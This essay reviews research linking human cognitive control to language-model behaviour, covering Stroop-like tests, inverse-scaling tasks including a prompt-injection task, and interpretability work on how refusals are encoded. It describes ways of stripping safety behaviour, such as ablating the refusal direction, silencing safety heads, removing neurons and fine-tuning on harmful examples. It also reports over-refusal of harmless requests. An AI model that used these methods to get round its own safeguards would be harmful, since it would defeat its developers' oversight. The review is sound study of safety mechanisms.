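Models were much more accurate under conflict when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. De Langis and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to reason this way, and accuracy rose from 47.1% to 91.0%. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 63.8% to 98.5%. The reasoning took hundreds of tokens, sometimes thousands, for a task that takes a person about half a second.

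People respond more slowly when the letters conflict, but the models' reasoning was as long on those trials as when all the letters called for the same response. The extra computation helped the models, but the conflict did not trigger it. If refusals work similarly, the length of a model's reasoning would be a poor guide to how close it came to complying.

### Coloured words in images

Models that accept images can take a test much closer to Stroop's. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, printed each of ten colour words in ten ink colours, giving 90 conflicting images and 10 matching ones. They tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, which score how well a caption fits an image, and six models that write answers.

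When the captions described the ink, CLIP picked the right one for 20% of the images where the word and ink colour conflicted, and SigLIP-2 did so for about 5%. When the captions described the word, both models were almost always right. CLIP can detect ink colour, since its choice matched the ink about 78% of the time when scrambled letters replaced the colour word. CLIP's activation patterns for words were about twice as strong as those for ink colours and easier to tell apart. Editing the word pattern changed the preferred caption every time, while editing the colour pattern changed it 37% of the time.

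This fits the account in which the stronger pathway determines the response, but Teker and colleagues did not vary training, so they can't show that practice made the word pattern stronger. CLIP also only matches captions to images. It has no instruction to maintain against a habit, so its errors cannot be failures of control in the usual sense.

The six models that write answers do follow instructions. Teker and colleagues asked them a deliberately ambiguous question: what colour was the word in the image? On conflicting images, Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, and LLaVA gave it 54% of the time. If a model took the question to be about the colour the word names, its answers would be counted as word bias.

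Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct named the ink colour correctly in 60.0% of conflicting images when the prompt simply asked for it, but in only 31.1% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word drew attention to it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a related effect in text models, where a concept became more likely after an instruction not to mention it, although one of the larger models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect.

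If the explanation is right, an instruction that supports the required answer should work better than one that names the response to avoid. But two prompts that differ in length and phrasing are weak evidence for it. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine other wordings, so almost any difference between prompts might matter.

### Weak control or a misread instruction

The 97% shows that Qwen2-VL could name the ink color. Its failures with other wordings could mean that it misunderstood the instruction, or that it understood the instruction but still answered with the written word. Accuracy on conflicting items would be the same either way. Similarly, failure rates for jailbreaks can't rule out the detector account.

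Hou and colleagues found that 51 of their 54 models named the colour label at above-chance rates on congruent items, where word and label match. They acknowledge that a model can do this by reading the word. Good scores on these items therefore don't show that a model understood the task. They also cite a study by Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis in which language models may have failed a memory task because they misunderstood it, rather than because their memory was limited.

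On a flanker task with two possible answers, a model that consistently reported the surrounding letters would get almost every conflicting string wrong. De Langis and colleagues' models got about half of them right, which looks more like two responses competing, with either able to win. But the researchers averaged accuracy over 30 prompts, so a model could also get this score by misreading half of the prompts and following the others perfectly. Accuracy for each prompt would distinguish these explanations.

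A control condition with the same instruction and no competing habit is better still. Wang's bland words serve as this control, because a model that misunderstood glossaries in general would do badly with "class" as well as "doctor". *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach. It adapts a test in which people sort words under pairings that either match or violate a stereotype, such as the one linking men with careers. The first stage measures how often a model answers in the required format, and the second measures interference only among those answers.

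By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate when the pairings went against gender stereotypes about careers. GPT-5 was 0.4 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering in the right format rules out the most basic misunderstanding of the task, but it does not prove that a model understood it.

### Longer lists and newer models

The best-known results on commercial models come from Patel, Wang and Fan's *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), a conference presentation that became a journal article in June 2026. They showed models images of lists of colour words and asked for the ink colour of each word. According to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicting words fell from 91% with five words to 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy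 was stable up to twenty words but dropped to 24% at forty, whereas people remain accurate on long lists.

List length alone does not explain the collapse. Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that accuracy was nearly perfect when rows of Xs replaced the words. The models could evidently find each item and name its colour, at least when there was no word to read. Patel argues that they lack a mechanism for enforcing a goal against a strong habit, and that the attention mechanism in current architectures can only make the habitual response less likely. The behaviour is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, since a weaker representation of ink colour, like the one in CLIP, could also cause models to give the word instead of the colour more often as the image gets crowded.

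Patel and colleagues had similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Those models date from 2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5 can already do the test flawlessly in its Thinking mode by writing and running code, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test*. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the conflict, like blurring one's vision so as not to read the word. That is a fair objection if the question is whether the model has inhibitory control, but a method that avoids the conflict would work just as well for a developer who wants reliable refusals.

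*Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests more recent models on a habit that developers themselves trained. The title refers to models' tendency to keep reasoning when told to answer directly. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out visible reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Stricter instructions to give only the answer reduced such reasoning, but in the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, they also cut average accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Models withheld this habit far less successfully than they withheld responses in the go/no-go task, but the two tasks differ. Written reasoning helps a model reach the right answer, while pressing for the wrong colour has no benefit, so the reasoning may persist as much because it is useful as because the habit is strong.

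## Inverse scaling: when familiar text beats the instruction

Language models usually do better at a task as they get larger. In inverse scaling, they do worse at a task as they get better at predicting text. In some known cases, an instruction in the prompt conflicts with a passage learned in pretraining, so these cases test whether models fail more often as their tendency to continue the learned passage gets stronger.

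The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. The organisers awarded no larger prizes because no submission included a strong enough argument that the failure would matter in practice. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, and most were base models.

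McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by likely cause. They put four under what they call a strong prior, a preference for repeating memorised text over following the prompt. For three of these, they gave the model two answers and counted it right if it gave the correct one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. People found all four tasks easy, and their answers always matched the key in samples of at least 50 items per task.

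### The four strong-prior tasks

In the Resisting Correction task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistake. One item has "prios" in place of "priors". Small models usually copied the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. In four model families, accuracy began to recover among the largest models, but the largest model beat the smallest only in DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

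The trend was worse in two model families whose developers had trained them further on human ratings of answers, even though such training should improve instruction-following. This may be because raters prefer correct spelling, so the training strengthened the models' habit of correcting errors. The prompts also lacked the dialogue format intended for one of the two families.

In Memo Trap, a model must give a familiar saying a new ending. In one item, it must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the memorised "fonder". Accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the task is flawed because a model could start with the memorised word and still finish with the required one.

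The Redefine task gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. For example, the model is told to redefine π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π, which is now 4. In every model family, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the families, the largest model scored at or below chance.

In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. The last sentence is a command, for example to list the Seven Dwarfs. The measure is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability. Loss fell as training compute increased to about 10²¹ operations, then rose again for larger models. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better at following instructions, including the one they should have ignored.

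This task fits the "strong prior" label less well than the others because the model errs by obeying a new command rather than reciting memorized text. It also shows that better instruction-following helps only if the model follows the right instruction.

### A saying with two endings

The Memo Trap item can be written as a contest between two numbers. Let h be the strength of the habit, meaning how far the log-probability of "fonder" exceeds that of "heavy" when the prompt contains no instruction. Let s be the support that the instruction adds to "heavy". The log-probability margin is then s − h, and if only these two endings count,

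P(heavy) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s − h))].

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Model | h | s | Margin, s − h | P(heavy) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Large | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.73 |

The instruction affects the medium model twice as much as the small one, but the medium model's tendency to complete the familiar saying has grown even more, so it gets the item wrong. The small model gets the item right mainly because it has barely learned the saying. A falling score is therefore not evidence that larger models follow instructions less well.

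The subtraction probably exaggerates the effect of habit, as it would have in Wang's redefinition tests. Researchers could check this for Memo Trap by running each item with and without its instruction.

### Stronger habits against better instruction-following

More pretraining should raise h, so errors should increase with size. McKenzie and colleagues cite a finding by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that models ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of the training data.

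But larger models should also make better use of the prompt, which would raise s and reduce errors. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) supports this for a simple habit, favouring common words whatever the context. In base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, doubling the latent dimensionality, a measure of a model's width, cut reliance on word frequency to about a quarter. Further training, mostly for reasoning and mathematics, reduced it in 12 of 13 models. Wang also found less interference in larger models. Still, the pull of one famous sentence could grow even if the general preference for common words weakens.

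*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a family of Google base models, on the prize tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in the contest. The table shows the percentage of items each model got right.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
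| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

On Memo Trap, the smallest model performed close to chance. Models followed the instruction less often as they grew to 62 billion parameters. At 540 billion, the model followed it somewhat more often but still chose the memorised ending most of the time. On Resisting Correction, performance began to recover at a smaller model size. On Redefine, models chose the familiar meaning more often with each increase in size.

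The first step in the table changes both model size and the amount of training text, because the smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. The partial recoveries on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction occurred among models trained on the same amount of text, so more text cannot explain them.

Wei and colleagues found that performance fell and then rose as models grew in 6 of the 11 prize tasks, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. They speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as completing the famous quote. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium ones do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. This explanation fits Memo Trap but not Resisting Correction, where the smallest model already got 92.6% right. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on both tasks the largest PaLM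 model still did worse than the smallest.

A single worked example in the prompt helped more than a nearly ninefold increase in model size. It raised the largest model's accuracy from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap, from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 82.7% to 98.4% on Resisting Correction. The example may have strengthened support for the required answer, or it may just have made the task clear. As with the Stroop tests, accuracy alone doesn't show which.

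### Practice during pretraining

Comparing models of different sizes is an indirect way to study practice. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) followed the same models through pretraining, much as MacLeod and Dunbar followed the same people through 20 days of shape naming. They tested eight Pythia base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens.

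Memo Trap accuracy fell with model size and with training, and it fell faster during training in the larger models. This is the clearest evidence that practice strengthens the memorised ending. Accuracy on Resisting Correction generally rose with size and training, and only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in training. Accuracy on Redefine showed no clear overall trend, although it seemed to decline in the two largest models.

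McKenzie and colleagues found that in Anthropic's larger base models, accuracy on Memo Trap and Redefine rose early in training and then fell. One possible explanation is that a model learns to use instructions before it knows the familiar text well enough for that text to override them. If so, both predictions are right, but at different stages of training, and the stage at which the familiar text starts to override the instructions depends on the cue.

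### Altered versions of famous puzzles

More recent studies use famous puzzles changed just enough to need a different answer. The memorised response in these studies is a whole solution rather than just the last word of a saying.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that they became trivial. One of the original puzzles describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

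They can't. Each meeting changes the three counts by −1, −1 and +2, which shifts their remainders on division by 3 by the same amount. The counts start with different remainders (1, 0 and 2), so they always will have different remainders. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, which all have remainder 0. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon.

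Models, including those trained to reason at length, did well on the hard originals and poorly on the easy versions, often because they reused steps from the famous solution. Malek and colleagues then reworded 64 of the easy puzzles so that they no longer resembled the originals. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the reworded puzzles, so the models could often do the reasoning, and the familiar wording had interfered. The rewording serves the same purpose as Wang's bland control words.

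Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *PHANTOM RECALL*, which tested eleven models on 25 puzzles and 149 variants of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and pairs 30 riddles with altered versions that have no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Friday" can just mean the day of the week.

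Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was not there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest, so the size of the drop varies widely even among models of similar age.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle better, its odds of solving it were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. This supports the idea that stronger habits cause more errors, though it is a correlation.

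People showed the reverse pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the participants had few or no memorised solutions to resist. The scores therefore don't show that people were better at resisting a habit. A fairer comparison would teach people the riddles first, as MacLeod and Dunbar taught people the names of shapes.

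A larger model can also do worse without any conflict with memorised text. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 standard benchmark problems. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. That average is partly a result of selection, since Hakim chose the 115 problems where the smaller models did better. But when Hakim asked for brief answers, the large models gained 26.3 points on these problems and the small ones lost 3.1. Hakim therefore attributes the gap to the large models' wordiness, and found little sign that memorisation caused it.

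### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that writes out its reasoning may detect that the instruction and the familiar answer differ. The largest PaLM model scored 65.9% on Memo Trap with one fixed example in the prompt, and 82.5% when that example included step-by-step reasoning.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the prize tasks, varying how long the models reasoned. On Resisting Correction, all three improved with longer reasoning. On Redefine, Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed about the same. On Memo Trap, the task that depends most directly on memorised text, o4-mini and o3 improved, while Sonnet 4 got worse when it began to use extended reasoning and then levelled off.

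Gema and colleagues also wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, the model reads the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then has to say how many rooms there are, which is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when the researchers asked for longer reasoning. The models often began by noting the resemblance to the paradox, then tried to apply its solution.

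Adding irrelevant mathematical statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly in o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. If distraction were the main problem, more irrelevant text should have lowered accuracy.

Distraction did cause errors in another of their tasks, which puts a simple counting question amid irrelevant mathematics. For example, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange and asked how many fruits you have. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when the researchers let the model choose how long to reason and compared its shorter and longer answers. In that comparison, confusion may have been a cause of the longer reasoning as well as a result of it.

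Some inverse scaling also remains when models that accept images use reasoning. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model had done worse than a smaller one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning eliminated the typical deficit, but the larger model still did worse in about a quarter of the cases.

The models tested in Riddle Riddle ran without extended reasoning, so they may score higher with it, and developers have since released stronger models. Malek and colleagues found that training a model to reason did not solve the problem in 2025, but their results don't show whether it persists in the leading models of late 2026.

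### What these tasks can show about refusals

The strong-prior tasks isolate the strength of a pretrained cue. Most of the items are harmless, so a failure to detect harm can't explain the errors. Researchers also know the memorised answer in advance, so they can measure how probable it is before they add an instruction.

But in these tasks the prompt asks for the required response, and in Memo Trap it even contains the required word. A user who makes a harmful request seldom asks for a refusal, so a refusal has to come mainly from safety fine-tuning, sometimes with help from a system prompt. A model could be good at following an instruction it has just read and poor at applying its safety training to an unfamiliar request, or the reverse.

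Many of the models in the prize had no safety training. One part of Memo Trap comes closer to testing a refusal, because models are asked for positive statements where the memorised text is harmful. McKenzie and colleagues report that models could reproduce racist Jim Crow laws in response. This shows that text learned in pretraining can override a benign request, but not how often the same text would override a trained refusal.

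The size of the effect in Memo Trap is a poor estimate of how much pretraining interferes with refusals in general, because a famous saying cues a memorized continuation much more strongly than most harmful requests do.

Like the detector account of refusals, the altered puzzles raise the question of whether a model misidentified the input or failed to suppress a competing response. A model that mistakes a trivial question for the birthday paradox has misidentified the problem and may never have considered the right answer. On the fruit-counting questions, however, models sometimes considered the simple answer in their reasoning before returning to the irrelevant mathematics, which looks more like competition between two responses. Training a model to recognise altered puzzles should help with the first kind of error but might do little for the second.

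Researchers could test how practice affects refusals by saving copies of a model at several points in pretraining, as was done for Pythia, and then giving each copy the same safety fine-tuning. If stronger habits weaken refusals, the later copies should comply more often with requests whose harmful continuation became more probable between those points. If they comply less often, their better use of the safety training must have outweighed any strengthening of the habit.

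## What safety training changes inside a model

To test whether a refusal suppresses an intact response, researchers have to look inside the model. If its developers have published the weights, they can read and alter its activations while it runs. Several teams have found components whose removal immediately makes the model give harmful answers again. The inhibition account predicts this result, but it could also occur if the component strengthened the refusal instead of suppressing the answer.

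### The refusal direction

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values, and the final version determines the logits. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the residual stream for a pattern that controls refusal.

They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the instruction ended. The refusal direction, r, is a difference of averages:

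r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

Arditi and colleagues computed an r for each layer and token position, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a second set of instructions while changing little else.

An invented example with two numbers per token shows what the interventions do. If the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then r is (4, 0), and the averages differ only in the first number. Adding r to the activation (1, 6) gives (5, 6), whose first number matches the harmful average. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Real models have thousands of numbers per token, and the direction combines many of them.

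Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters by removing or adding a direction in their internal activations that is linked to refusal. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, then refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

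Most other abilities barely changed. Removing the direction moved Llama 3 70B's score from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes. The harmful answers came back without retraining and were coherent. This counts against the replacement account, which predicts confused or unrelated text once the refusal is gone.

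This result does not establish inhibition because, as with the log-probability margin, the direction might either strengthen the refusal or weaken the helpful answer. Telling these cases apart requires tracking the two logits separately, as Wang did when patching activations for redefined words.

Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. In that case, removing it would stop the model from recognising harmful requests, and its failure to refuse them would support the detector account.

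Multiple-choice questions can test whether the refusal direction suppresses knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter, but it made the model less likely to refuse when it had to answer in its own words. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model refuses, not whether it can retrieve the fact. The test is not decisive, because in Llama-3.1-8B the direction was already less active on multiple-choice questions, so there was less to remove.

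### Several directions and a shared one

Later work found that more than a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of directions that result from mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions.

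Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because removing one in an early layer may weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that stay equally active when the others are removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these together produced more harmful answers. If refusals do suppress what the model learned in pretraining, they do so through several mechanisms that can work separately.

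One of Arditi and colleagues' results also suggests that refusal depends on more than a single direction. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The Qwen models showed no such difference.

Models also refuse when they don't know an answer, and Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of closely matched requests. A request for someone's phone number, for example, can be unanswerable because the person is fictional, or inappropriate because the person is real. In six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles).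 Features specific to each kind appeared mainly in later layers.

A classifier trained on the activations behind safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals (chance is 50%). Much of the refusal direction may therefore represent declining to answer in general. Because a model can say "I don't know" without suppressing a harmful answer, this overlap makes a mechanism specific to suppressing harmful answers less likely. The model could still have a general stopping mechanism, like the one Wessel and Anderson propose for people.

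### Attention heads that pull in opposite directions

An attention head is a component that carries information from one token to another. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. They silenced the most influential heads one at a time, in a setting where the model already gave some harmful answers. They called a head a safety head if silencing it made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if silencing it made them less common.

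They then multiplied the output of selected heads by five while Llama-2-7B-Chat answered. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Benchmark | No change | Three safety heads strengthened | Three continuation heads strengthened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

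One version of the intervention, which boosted safety heads and counteracted continuation heads, cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11%. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads cut them only to 24%.

Deng and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between a drive to continue text, inherited from pretraining, and defences added by safety training. Competition is a reasonable description, since strengthening either side changes the outcome. But they did not show that the safety heads act on the continuation heads, which inhibition would require. They also studied chat models, which are trained extensively to answer users, so the "continuation" heads' influence may come partly from post-training.

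The evidence comes from one type of jailbreak, tested on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024). Deng and colleagues cut off every output after 32 tokens, about two sentences. The percentages therefore measure how answers begin, and a model that started to comply and later stopped would count as a failure.

The changes that make a safety-trained model refuse may also lie mostly outside its attention heads. Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes each token's activations separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. In one pair, copying all the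 MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on each of three benchmarks, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10.

In five of six searches, transplanting more blocks of MLP layers sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks must interact. In this pair, transplanting the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal, and the resulting model refused 11 of 30 harmless requests. Both results weaken the idea that safety training adds a self-contained brake to an otherwise unchanged model. They are still compatible with Deng and colleagues' findings, because a refusal can depend on attention heads that safety training hardly altered.

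### Recognising harm and carrying out a refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) separated recognizing a harmful request from refusing it, two steps that the refusal direction may combine. They compared 18 base models (1 to 27 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. To measure recognition, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. To measure refusal, they calculated how much each component raised the logits of typical refusal words relative to words that begin a compliant answer.

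The base models already carried clear information about harm, which was easiest to read in the output of early attention layers, and post-training did not systematically make it clearer. But the MLPs' contribution to refusal on harmful requests, compared with harmless ones, increased in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models. It also shifted towards the output, with the final quarter of the layers supplying 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the median base model and 64% after post-training.

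Zong and colleagues found the most important MLP weights earlier, in layers 8 to 11 of models with 28 or 32 layers. The two results may describe different points in one process, since a change in the middle of a network can affect the output by changing what later layers compute. Weng and colleagues' refusal score can locate the refusal but, like the log-probability margin, can't show whether anything is being suppressed.

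Other studies support the separation between harm and refusal signals. In the multilingual model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the signal for harm was weak and peaked in the middle layers. The change that accompanied a refusal was large and came late in the network, and its cosine similarity with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the directions for harm and refusal diverge in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some layers to save computation, describes cases in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful, but whether the model refused or complied depended on whether it ran or skipped a single later layer.

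To test whether their safety heads help detect harm or produce refusals, Deng and colleagues told the model to answer harmful requests with a word of acceptance and harmless ones with a word of refusal. In Llama-2, silencing the safety heads cut the detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads contribute to detection. In Qwen2.5, silencing them made no difference, but strengthening them fivefold cut apparent detection from 97.1% to 44.6%. They conclude that the stronger heads made Qwen refuse harmful requests even though the task called for acceptance. If so, refusal was the habit that overrode an instruction, much as the habit of reading a word interferes with naming its ink colour in the Stroop task.

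The two steps can be compared to those in the stop-signal task, where people can fail by missing the tone or by not cancelling the button press in time. Models can likewise carry information about harm and still comply. Weng and colleagues' interventions suggest that the steps are also causally linked. Altering early attention shifted the refusal score, and restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers removed much of the shift.

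The comparison is weaker in other respects. A stop signal arrives separately from the cue to respond and interrupts an action being prepared, whereas the harm is part of the request. Weng and colleagues also tracked six models that write out their reasoning before answering. Information about harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak until just before the answer, then jumped. This looks more like choosing a response when it is time to answer than cancelling one already being prepared.

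Many systems also recognise something in one step and act on it in another. An email filter, for example, scores a message as spam and then moves it to a folder, without anything resembling self-control. Finding two steps inside a model therefore rules out some simple versions of the detector account, but is only weak evidence for inhibition over competition.

### Refusals before safety training

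Base models already refuse some harmful requests, which they should not do if safety training worked purely by suppressing a pretrained response. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average, and the chat versions 90%. On average, both refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

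In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction from the chat model also worked in the base model. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%, and removing it almost eliminated them. Further training apparently strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

The source of that mechanism is less clear. Both models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included ChatGPT's refusals. Developers also increasingly filter pretraining data or add synthetic text, which makes base models less distinct from chat models. LLaMA 1 7B, trained on older data, still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often in short, blunt statements. Removing the direction did not work on this model, which suggests that its later training changed the mechanism more.

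According to a reply under the post, Pythia 12B, a base model with public training data, refused 13% of the time. When the prompt described a polite and helpful assistant, the rate rose to 100%, although in many of these refusals the model said it didn't understand or couldn't help. This supports Marks and colleagues' idea that a model refuses because the character it is simulating would refuse. Pretraining text includes people turning down requests, so a description of the speaker can make refusals more likely without any safety training.

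In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, for the parts that produce these refusals. The models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. In each model, removing a set of neurons containing under 1% of the parameters eliminated refusals. On another benchmark, removing these neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48% to 88–91% across the models. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

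This looks like a brake that existed before safety training, but the search method favours results that look this way. Yu and colleagues selected the neurons so that they would produce refusals on their own and the rest of the model would comply. The results carried over to requests from other datasets, so the split is not just an artefact of the examples used in the search. However, repeated searches of the same model found sets that shared only 26% of their components on average. Because many different sets of neurons can produce this split, no single set can be identified as the inhibitor.

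Refusals in base models rule out only the simplest form of suppression, in which a model learns harmful responses in pretraining and all of its restraint in safety training. Pretraining teaches some of both, and safety training then makes refusal more likely. A version of the inhibition account could still be correct if the pretrained refusal mechanism worked by suppressing compliance, but competition between two learned responses explains the same facts with fewer assumptions.

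### How further training removes refusals

Developers often let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and this can remove its refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a defence against this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, using five models that can write code, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. As a baseline, they fine-tuned each model without the defence on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before this fine-tuning, the average probability that a response would open with a refusal was between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model. Afterwards, it was between 0.03 and 0.07. The average share of harmful answers on three tests of malicious coding rose from 52% to 95%.

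The defence added a fixed set of eight harmful requests to every training step and trained the model to keep refusing them. This brought the probability that a response opened with a refusal back up to between 0.34 and 0.77 and cut harmful answers to 23%. Protecting only the model's original preferences at the first token of the response left harmful answers at 72%.

The baseline is good evidence that the ability to write malicious code had survived safety training. The 300 examples covered harmful requests in general, not malicious code in particular, and were too few to teach programming. After training on them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave harmful answers to between 92% and 98% of the coding requests, depending on the test, up from between 8% and 31%. These percentages somewhat overstate its ability, because the grader also counted answers that engaged with a request without fulfilling it.

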